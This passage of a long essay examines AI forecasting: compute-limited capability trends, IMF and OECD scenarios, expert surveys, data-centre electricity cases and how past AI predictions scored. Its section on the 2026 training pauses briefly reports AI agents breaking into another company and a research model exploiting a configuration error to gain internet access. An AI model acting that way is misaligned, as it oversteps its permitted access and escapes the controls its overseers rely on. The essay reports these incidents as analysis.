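The delay is longer at 80% because more of the wait falls in the slow period. Hypothetically, if the time horizon doubled every 6 months for two years and every 18 months after that, a target five doublings away would be reached in 3.5 years instead of 2.5, and one eight doublings away in 8 years instead of 4.

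Whitfill and colleagues' result changes little if human researchers also contribute to algorithms. Halving the growth of computing power then reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But if the benefit of extra computing power levels off, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

The model's most important assumption is that AI researchers can't make up for a shortage of computing power. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out a self-sustaining acceleration from better software alone. The record since 2024 also counts against the model, because METR's doubling time shortened a great deal, and the model can explain that only if the growth rate of research compute rose in proportion.

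Its dates are also outdated. In METR's measurements, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% time horizon of about 4 hours in spring 2026, which is 5.4 doublings short of a month. At a doubling time of four months, AI would reach month-long tasks around the start of 2028, before the slowdown had much effect. The seven-year delay is therefore a poor guide to those tasks. The mechanism still matters for tasks that take people a year or more, because AI is more likely to reach those after growth in computing power has slowed.

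### The training pauses of 2026

Companies can also decide to pause training. OpenAI did so twice in 2026, and no trend fitted before that summer contained anything similar. The first pause followed the discovery that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, describes a narrower pause, in which the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

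The second pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error in September and gained limited internet access. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company refers to reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models, and gives the length of the pause as 11 days, so the pause began on 20 September.

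Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

These interruptions were short compared with the time AI takes to improve noticeably. Eleven days is a tenth of METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days. Even if OpenAI had made no progress during those days, its next milestone would have come only 11 days later. The industry's next record would probably have been delayed by less, because rivals kept working.

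Repeated pauses would have a larger effect, since they would change the slope as well as the starting point. OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. OpenAI's two pauses total about 25 days. If every developer lost 25 days of progress each quarter, a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 5 months.

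### What an omission does to the forecast

A forecaster can include such developments by giving each a probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is four years from some milestone at the present pace. After one year, with three years of work left at that pace, there is a 30% chance that the pace doubles, perhaps because AI speeds up research, and a 20% chance that it halves, perhaps because chips run short.

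| Pace after the first year | Chance | Remaining wait after the first year | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 30% | 1.5 years | 2.5 years |
| Stays the same | 50% | 3 years | 4 years |
| Halves | 20% | 6 years | 7 years |

The median arrival time is 4 years, the same as the simple trend gives, and the mean is 4.15 years (0.3 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 7). Leaving out both developments barely changes the central estimate, but it hides the spread from 2.5 to 7 years. Someone who needs three years to prepare would conclude from the trend that they have time to spare, but there is a 30% chance that they don't.

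The mean arrival date is later than the trend's date even though a speed-up is likelier than a slowdown, because halving the pace delays arrival by three years and doubling it brings arrival forward by only one and a half. Forecasters who average the paces instead of the dates miss this. They would get an average pace after the first year of 1.2 times the present one, which would put arrival at 3.5 years, about eight months earlier than the mean date.

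## Default scenarios in which nothing goes wrong

The IMF and the OECD each publish one central path for the world economy. Like most official economic outlooks, these forecasts are not averages of possible outcomes weighted by probability. Both organisations leave a crash in AI investment out of the central path and describe it separately, as a risk or an alternative scenario. People who quote the forecasts usually quote only the central path.

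### The most likely path and the average

A forecaster who has to publish a single scenario will usually choose the most likely one. Suppose it depends on five conditions, such as a war ending on time or investors staying confident, and each has an 85% chance of holding, independently of the others. The chance that all five hold is 0.85⁵, or 44%. The chance that one particular condition fails and the other four hold is only 8%, so the default scenario is much more likely than any single alternative. Even so, there is a 56% chance that at least one condition fails.

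If growth is 3.3% on the default path, and each of five conditions has a 15% chance of failing and lowers growth by 0.4 points when it fails, then 0.75 conditions fail on average (5 × 0.15) and average growth is 3.0%. A forecaster who judges every condition correctly and publishes the most likely path still reports a number 0.3 points above the average.

Surprises can raise or lower the average. In the next invented example, good and bad surprises are equally likely and differ only in size.

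| Outcome | Chance | Growth, economy exposed to a crash | Growth, economy exposed to a boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad surprise | 15% | −1% | 2% |
| Default | 70% | 3% | 3% |
| Good surprise | 15% | 4% | 10% |
| Average | | 2.55% | 3.9% |

The most likely and median growth rates are both 3% in each economy, so a forecaster who reports only those figures hides the difference between the two economies. That difference matters a great deal to a government deciding how much to keep in reserve, though not to someone who only wants to know the most likely outcome.

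### The IMF and OECD outlooks of late 2026

In October 2026, the IMF forecast global growth of 3.1% for that year and 3.4% for 2027. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that governments keep their established policies, inflation-adjusted exchange rates stay at their August level, and oil costs an average of $95.74 a barrel in 2026 and $87.39 in 2027. According to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the forecast also assumes that the boom in AI demand moderates and that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, which the war with Iran had disrupted, resume by March.

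The IMF's default scenario for AI lies between a crash and a continuing boom. METR's capability trend comes from years when investment in computing power was growing rapidly, and Whitfill and colleagues' model predicts slower progress if that growth slows. A forecaster who takes AI's future abilities from METR's trend and the state of the economy from the IMF may therefore be making inconsistent assumptions, with a continued boom behind the first and a slowdown behind the second.

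凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes three IMF scenarios for AI. In the best, widespread use of AI raises productivity and brings strong growth with low inflation. In another, AI works as promised, but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up, so inflation and interest rates rise before the productivity gains arrive. In the worst, AI or its profits disappoint investors, American investment falls, Asian exports suffer and share prices collapse. The IMF stressed that these were not forecasts and did not say which was most likely.

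The slump would cut global GDP by 1.1% by 2028 and American output by 1.8%, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). In the Chinese article, global growth falls by up to 1.3 percentage points in 2028. These figures measure different things and are hard to reconcile. If growth in 2028 were 1.3 points lower and GDP ended that year only 1.1% lower, GDP in 2027 would have to be slightly above the baseline, which would be odd if the slump had already begun. The GDP loss is the better figure to use in calculations because its meaning is clearer.

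Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026) reports that the OECD's outlook of 4 December forecasts global growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028. Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, quotes the outlook's scenario in which an AI-driven market crash coincides with higher energy prices. Growth would then be about 0.7 points lower in 2027, at 2.6%, and 0.6 points lower in 2028, at 2.7%, leaving GDP about 1.3% below the central path by the end of 2028. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, said that the crash was not a prediction for the next year.

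Scarpetta also said the risks "could compound", according to The Straits Times' *OECD hikes global growth outlook despite energy shock* (2026). AI companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another, so trouble at one can spread to others. In *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026), IMF head Georgieva adds that the largest data-centre companies' share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. She warns that losses could spread around the world because foreigners own so many AI assets.

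If such links make the five conditions all hold or all fail together, the chance of the default path rises from 44% to 85%, but there is also a 15% chance of losing 2 points of growth at once. Average growth stays at 3.0% if the losses simply add up, and falls if each failure makes the others worse. A default scenario can therefore be very likely and still be a poor guide to average growth.

Both organisations acknowledge that growth is more likely to fall far below their central path than to rise as far above it. Scarpetta called the risks "tilted to the downside", and the IMF's chief economist, Silvana Tenreyro, used nearly the same words, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). Neither organisation gives a probability for the AI crash, so readers can't work out how far average growth across the possible outcomes lies below the central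 path. If the OECD's bad case had a one-in-four chance and growth otherwise followed the central path, average growth in 2027 would be 3.1% instead of 3.3%.

The central paths may also leave out gains. The OECD says AI could add more to growth than it currently projects, and that wider and more intensive use could raise productivity growth by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year. Georgieva says AI could raise global growth by about half a point a year over the next decade. If none of her half point is already in the baseline, two years of it would raise GDP by 1%, almost exactly offsetting the IMF's slump if the two were equally likely. After ten years it would raise GDP by about 5%, while the damage from a slump would probably have stopped growing. A default scenario with neither the slump nor the boost could easily be too optimistic for 2028 and too pessimistic for 2036.

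### A condition that failed in 2026

A failed condition does not necessarily make a forecast too high, as the 2026 outlooks show. In June, the OECD forecast global growth of 2.8% for the year, assuming that oil prices would start to fall from mid-year. If the turmoil lasted longer, it expected growth of 2.1%, according to Jiji Press' *OECD Lowers 2026 Global Economic Growth to 2.8 Pct* (2026). The turmoil did last longer, and in October the IMF was still waiting for the Strait of Hormuz to reopen. Yet by December the OECD had raised its 2026 estimate to 3.2%.

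In its April 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF replaced its usual baseline with a "reference forecast" because events were moving too fast for one consistent set of assumptions. The IMF assumed in this forecast that the war would be limited and its disruptions would fade by mid-2026. They didn't fade, but the IMF's October forecast for the year was about as high as its most optimistic April scenario.

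Companies and governments had adapted by drawing down reserves, finding other suppliers and using less oil. The IMF's deputy research director, Petya Koeva Brooks, said growth would have been 2.5% without these measures. The AI investment boom also continued, which offset some of the damage from expensive energy. A year earlier, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) and the OECD's *Global economy proves resilient but remains fragile* (2025) had both listed an end to the boom among the risks.

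Shocks are easier to list than the ways people will respond to them, so a bad scenario can exaggerate the harm. But this evidence covers only one year of one crisis, and some of the responses can't be repeated. Xinhua quotes the OECD's warning that resilience has used up buffers "that are now wearing thin". An AI crash in 2027 would hit households with less in savings and governments with less room to borrow.

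### What economists expect if AI progresses quickly

One way round the problem is to ask people for probabilities as well as forecasts. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did so for the United States in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 academic economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts (employees of AI companies and AI policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title.

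Karger and colleagues described three states that AI might reach by 2030:

| Scenario | Freelance software work | Research | Robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI handles half of the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | AI handles almost all jobs that take five days | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Do the dishes as fast as people | 47% |
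| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelancers | Does years of research in months or days | Assist in any home or factory | 14% |

In these scenarios, AI counts as having an ability only if it can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would adopt it.

Moderate progress is the most likely scenario, but its probability is below one half. An economist who based a forecast on it alone would probably be wrong about the state of AI.

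Respondents also gave forecasts that allowed for everything they thought might happen. The median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5% a year in every group, compared with about 2.0% in typical medium-term baselines from government agencies and private forecasters. Part of that gap may arise because official baselines usually assume that present policies continue, while respondents could allow for policy changes.

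In the rapid scenario, the economists' median growth forecast rises only to 3.5%. Their reasons for expecting modest growth included slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. Some also mentioned war, social collapse and existential risk from AI, which an official baseline would leave out. The economists expected a larger change in the labour force, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050 in the rapid scenario, about half of it due to AI.

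If the economists' overall forecast of 2.5% were a probability-weighted average of the three scenarios, rapid progress would contribute 0.49 points (0.14 × 3.5) and the other two scenarios would contribute the remaining 2.01. Growth would then average 2.3% when progress is slow or moderate, so the possibility of rapid progress would raise the overall average by less than 0.2 points. This calculation is rough because it combines median growth rates with average probabilities, but it shows how economists can take rapid progress seriously and still forecast growth close to the historical trend.

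The result changes if rapid progress has larger effects. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has growth of 15.4% in the year to 2030. Using that figure instead of 3.5%, with the same 14% probability, raises the average to 4.2%. The most likely scenario would stay the same. Karger and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a statistical breakdown of the answers. They find that experts disagree about the long run mainly because they differ on what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they differ on how soon they expect it.

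Even within the rapid scenario, the economists were unsure how fast the economy would grow. Their 80% interval for growth in 2050 ran from 1% to 7%, which extends further above the median of 3.5% than below it, and compounding increases this asymmetry. Over 24 years, an economy grows 1.3-fold at 1% a year, 2.3-fold at 3.5% and 5.1-fold at 7%. A common shortcut estimates the average by weighting the outer two values at 30% each and the middle one at 40%, which here yields 2.8-fold. The average economy of 2050 would therefore be over 20% larger than the median one, even with AI progress fixed at "rapid".

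Some of the probabilities may already be out of date. Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour time horizon, came out in the month the survey ended. On METR's tests, AI could already do about half of the software jobs that take a person a day, which is the level the slow scenario describes for 2030. The scenario had not fully arrived, because success rates were much lower in OpenAI's records of real research work, and the scenario also requires low cost, reliability and household robots. But a repeat of the survey now would probably give slow progress less than 39%.

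### Conditions that disappear in quotation

The OECD called its June forecast the "time-limited disruption scenario", a name that includes its main condition (OECD, 2026). Jiji Press reported in its headline only that the OECD had lowered its global growth forecast to 2.8%. The assumption about oil prices came in the next paragraph, so anyone who repeated just the headline left out the condition.

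News reports also get forecast figures wrong. The Straits Times' article on the December outlook reports that the OECD raised its forecast for 2027 by three percentage points to 3%, which would mean it had previously expected no growth. Xinhua's figure of 3.3% is more plausible.

Leaving out a forecast's condition can shift the date by years for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts gave a median date of 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel considered 80% likely. Together, these answers imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The date is often quoted without its condition, as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which must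 happen after 2050.

The AI Futures Project's timelines are conditional instead on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. A government ban would break that condition, and so would a long version of the training pauses of 2026. Quoted without this condition, the date looks like an all-things-considered forecast, which would be later. The same is true of the panel's 2050. Comparing the two dates is a poor way to measure how much the forecasters disagree, because the panel's date assumes that AGI arrives this century, while the Project's assumes that nobody holds it back.

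The institute also made a subtler mistake in reporting the expert panel's forecasts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, much as Karger and colleagues did, and asked what share of the panel would eventually pick each scenario as the closest to reality. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, but an expected share of the panel is different from a probability. Suppose an expert is certain that 60% of the panel will choose moderate progress, 25% slow and 15% rapid. That expert would answer 15% for rapid progress while seeing no chance that it will be the panel's most common choice. The two numbers match only if everyone on the panel will agree. Karger and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for probabilities directly.

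### Four cases for data-centre electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, named and quantified its alternative scenarios in *Energy and AI* (2025). It estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. In its base case, they use about 945 TWh in 2030. If use grew at a constant annual percentage rate, it would be about 476 TWh in 2025, and the 2030 figure would be about twice that.

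| Case | Main assumption | Use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI and fewer obstacles to building data centres | Over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Growth follows the present outlook for the industry | About 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI and other services, met with more efficient hardware and software | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption of AI, with local bottlenecks and tight supplies | About 700 TWh |

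In the base case, electricity use grows by about 15% a year until 2030 but by only about 5% a year from then until 2035. The 2030 figure alone does not show this slowdown. Extending the first rate to 2035 would give about 1,880 TWh, more than even the Lift-Off case.

The cases also have different causes, which makes them more useful than a plain range. The High Efficiency case combines low electricity use with as much AI as the base case, while the Headwinds case combines it with less AI. An economist estimating AI's effect on productivity would have to distinguish the two, though an electricity company could treat them alike. Even in the Headwinds case, data centres use about 70% more electricity in 2035 than in 2024, and none of the four cases describes a crash severe enough to leave the industry smaller than it was.

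### Why planners still need one path

A finance ministry has to put one number for tax revenue in its budget, and an electricity company has to decide whether to build a power station. Neither can work directly from a range of possible outcomes, and the average can be a poor substitute for the most likely path. If an AI boom would bring growth of 5% and a crash would bring −1%, with equal chances, the average is 2%, and a budget based on it would fit neither outcome. A single coherent path also keeps the parts of a plan consistent, so that one department doesn't assume cheap oil while another assumes expensive oil.

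Stating a forecast's conditions also helps people learn from its errors. The IMF estimates that oil above $130 a barrel through the first quarter of 2027 would take half a point off that year's growth. If oil stays that expensive and growth comes in at 2.9%, the IMF will have been wrong about the oil price but right about its effect on growth. If growth is 2.9% with oil at the assumed price and the strait open, something else in the forecast was wrong. People couldn't distinguish these errors if the IMF had published only a single all-things-considered number.

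This defence works only for conditions that are precise enough to check. Readers can check an oil price of $87.39, but they can't check whether a boom in AI demand "moderates" unless the forecaster attaches a figure. If spending on data centres rises by 30% after rising by 60%, readers will disagree about whether the boom has moderated.

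## Whether AI forecasts have been too low

By late 2026, many AI forecasts had come due, and several people had scored them. Todd (2026) looked back over 18 months of AI progress and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated it. Other records include some forecasts that were about right and some that were much too high.

An occasional low forecast is normal. Forecasters systematically underestimate AI if their forecasts are lower than the results on average, over many independent questions.

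### How to test for a bias

To judge whether an average error is more than bad luck, divide it by its standard error:

t = average error / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the errors and n is the number of questions. With a few dozen questions, chance rarely produces a value below about −2, but with only four, a value must be below about −3 to be equally rare.

The formula works only if the questions are independent, and AI benchmarks are not. A better model usually scores higher on most of them, which is why Ho and colleagues could describe each model with a single capability number. Someone who underestimates how fast language models will improve is therefore likely to be too low on every benchmark at once. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, then n questions tell us only as much about the average as this many independent ones:

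effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Four benchmarks with a correlation of 0.8 provide as much evidence as 1.2 independent questions, so missing all four is closer to making one error than four. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand benchmarks would count as only two independent questions.

The average error can also be negative when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that a company's revenue is equally likely to be $10 billion, $20 billion or $60 billion. The median forecast is $20 billion but the average result is $30 billion, so over many such questions the errors average −$10 billion. For quantities like this, it is better to check whether results land above the median forecast more often than below it.

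The choice of questions can also make forecasts look too low. People mostly write questions about things AI can't do yet. If forecasters give each of 40 unrelated feats a 2.5% chance, they should expect one of them to happen, and reporting only that one makes good forecasts look too low. Benchmarks have a similar problem because their designers pick tasks that current models fail. Models fail some of these tasks for reasons that developers can quickly fix, and companies then focus on the benchmarks that attract attention. Scores on a new benchmark can therefore rise faster than AI improves in general. OpenAI's o3 raised the record on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to around 25% within a month of the test's release, according to Epoch AI.

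Selection can also make forecasters look too optimistic. The anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger logs the loudest public predictions about AI in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By August 2026 it had settled five predictions and marked four of them as missed, including predictions that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. In all four cases, the forecaster expected AI to advance faster than it did. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so a list of them will contain many such misses whatever the average forecaster believed.

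### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute later scored the 38 of the 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

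Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, lists the probabilities that participants had given to the AI results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
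| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the gold level in July 2025. Both groups had given this less than a 10% chance, so their median dates must have been later.

How strongly the table counts against the forecasters depends on how independent the four results are. If each percentage is treated as the chance of a result at least that good, and the results were independent, well-calibrated superforecasters would see all four land in their top 20% only about once in 600 times. If all four results reflected a single event, the rapid improvement of language models, this would happen one time in five. For the experts, the corresponding chances are about 4% and 44%. The superforecasters' AI forecasts were clearly too low, but the table doesn't establish that their next ones would be too.

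Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the error. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their forecasts were closer on AI and further off on climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

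Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that didn't happen and quantities that moved slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still did not beat the trend rule. That comparison pools all subjects, so it can't show whether the trend rule would have got the AI questions right.

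A better test of bias will come in 2030, when more of the questions resolve. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the results. Half of the respondents expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group expected much faster progress than most forecasters. The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath in this table include o3.

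| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
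| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the errors were +7.1, −20, −12.6 and −0.7 points. Their average is −6.6 points, with a standard error of 6.0 (t = −1.1). This is not good evidence of bias, even before allowing for the correlation between benchmarks. The RE-Bench forecast was almost exact.

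Cybench was the largest benchmark miss. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations forecasters wrote and suggested two reasons. Some forecasters reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, because such scores would invite scrutiny. This second error was about what companies would report, not what their models could do.

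Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The models Epoch AI has run on the benchmark have together solved 87% of its problems, so a single model would have had to solve more than all of them together to reach the forecast 88%.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Forecasters gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. If the probabilities were right and the questions were independent, there was a 12% chance that all three would rise, so the result is only mildly surprising.

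Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be due to chance. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its staff did well overall but did worst where they expected too much progress, which was on RE-Bench for two of them and on SWE-bench Verified for the third.

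The forecasters' stated uncertainty was also reasonable for benchmarks, where their 80% intervals contained the result between 70% and 87% of the time. For revenue, the intervals contained the result only 58% of the time.

### The slower panels

Other groups did much worse over the same period. Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI in August 2025. He forecast that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 23% by the end of 2026. His forecast was well above the average forecasts of the panel's experts and superforecasters, and of the public. The best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

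Most panellists also expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models passed that in April. Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The score was already 94% in September 2026.

The AI Digest forecasters expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025. Months later, Todd forecast a lower score for a date a year after theirs. Two groups can therefore have opposite records on the same benchmark in the same year, which makes it hard to attribute one bias to all AI forecasters.

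The longest gap comes from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the seven in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, so the forecast was probably too late, but this is not certain. This miss is closely related to the FrontierMath and olympiad misses, since all three come from underestimating AI at mathematics.

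### Forecasts that ran too fast

The *AI 2027* scenario provides the most detailed record of a forecast that predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the scenario's writers estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. A pace of 50% means that reality takes twelve months to reach a level the scenario reaches in six.

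They estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

The 65% figure depends on how the results are combined. The AI Futures Project first averaged within categories, because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. One important entry, METR's 80% time horizon, also depends on the baseline. It was growing at 66% of the pace in the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a central path from the underlying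 model, it was growing at 104% of the predicted pace.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, and used 75% in its own forecasts. Part of the increase may come from the choice of questions, since the new grading dropped the old benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified. The scenario's section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up well, but the section on mid-2026, in which China brings its AI projects together under state direction, mostly had not.

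Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in the newest comparison, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November. They used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI now makes the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which would put this speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. The result covers one quantity at one company and relies on METR's tentative estimate of AI's share in the acceleration, so it doesn't replace the August grading. It does suggest that some specialists had been too cautious. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

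The verdict on a revenue forecast can depend heavily on when it is scored. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, judged that AI revenue was well below the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched. It relied on reports from spring 2026 that put OpenAI's revenue at about $25 billion and Anthropic's at $19–20 billion. By July, according to Todd, the two companies' combined revenue had reached $100 billion.

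### Capability against impact

Panels of experts and superforecasters have underestimated AI capability since 2022, often by a wide margin. People who follow the field closely and extrapolate recent trends have been much closer, while *AI 2027* forecast too much progress. These results are for performance on tests. Naam finds that time horizons on real work inside OpenAI are growing more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied.

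Forecasts of impact were too low on revenue, too high on public concern and about right on the wider economy. As well as the AI Digest miss, there was one by superforecasters, who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, a level the companies passed in July. Even *AI 2027* projected $38 billion for the largest company in September 2026, when Anthropic had around $65 billion. These misses all concern the unusually fast growth of the same few companies, so they also amount to little more than one error. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

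The panel's forecast of AI use at work was only slightly low. Most members expected people to do 4% of work tasks with AI by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. This is a weak test of the economic forecasts because, on Korinek and colleagues' assumptions, AI had so far added too little to productivity to distinguish Acemoglu's forecast from a much higher one.

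Epoch AI suspects that forecasters do worse on impact because they have less good data to extrapolate from. That is consistent with the 2025 survey, where the forecast intervals missed the actual value most often on revenue.

### What caused the misses

An outdated starting value explains part of the revenue miss in the 2025 survey. AI Digest gave its forecasters a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $22 billion and removed nearly half of the miss on a log scale. But many forecasters wrote that they expected revenue to grow two to three times. Tripling $6.4 billion gives $19 billion, which removes only a little over a quarter of the miss. The rest is because forecasters underestimated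 growth, which was 4.8-fold.

Forecasts for FrontierMath also depended on which models were out when they were made. The median forecast made before o3 came out was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. The close overall match was partly luck, because the starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose best result for o3 was about 18.7%. On Epoch AI's measure, models gained 22 points during the year, whereas forecasters had expected 16.

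One bad input can make a forecast wrong even when the others are accurate. According to Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Ajeya Cotra came close on the growth of spending and the price of computing in an earlier forecast. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. She had based her estimate mainly on one paper about an old image-recognition task, and researchers later found that algorithms improve much more slowly on such easy tasks than at the frontier.

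Todd attributes his low forecasts partly to which years of data he used to estimate the trend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also judged progress by raw benchmark percentages, which make early gains look smaller than they are.

Starting values can also make a forecast too high. *AI 2027* assumed that AI was already speeding up software research noticeably in early 2025. METR then published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools, and the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate for early 2025. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original assumption for the start of the year. The grading therefore shows almost no progress on this measure, although the AI Futures Project thinks there was a good deal of progress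 during the year.

The 2022 misses may have occurred because the forecasts omitted reasoning models, which did not exist when the tournament closed and later produced the gold-level result at the olympiad. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the participants would have got the date right if they had known about such models. They might also have underestimated ordinary language models.

The choice of default scenario explains some of the gap between *AI 2027* and reality. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) chose 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later, so they thought reality was more likely to run behind the scenario than ahead of it. Lifland, a member of the team, had a median of 2030 for an AI that surpasses the best human programmers, while the team's model gave December 2028. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace therefore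 implies a smaller error in their own forecasts than in the scenario.

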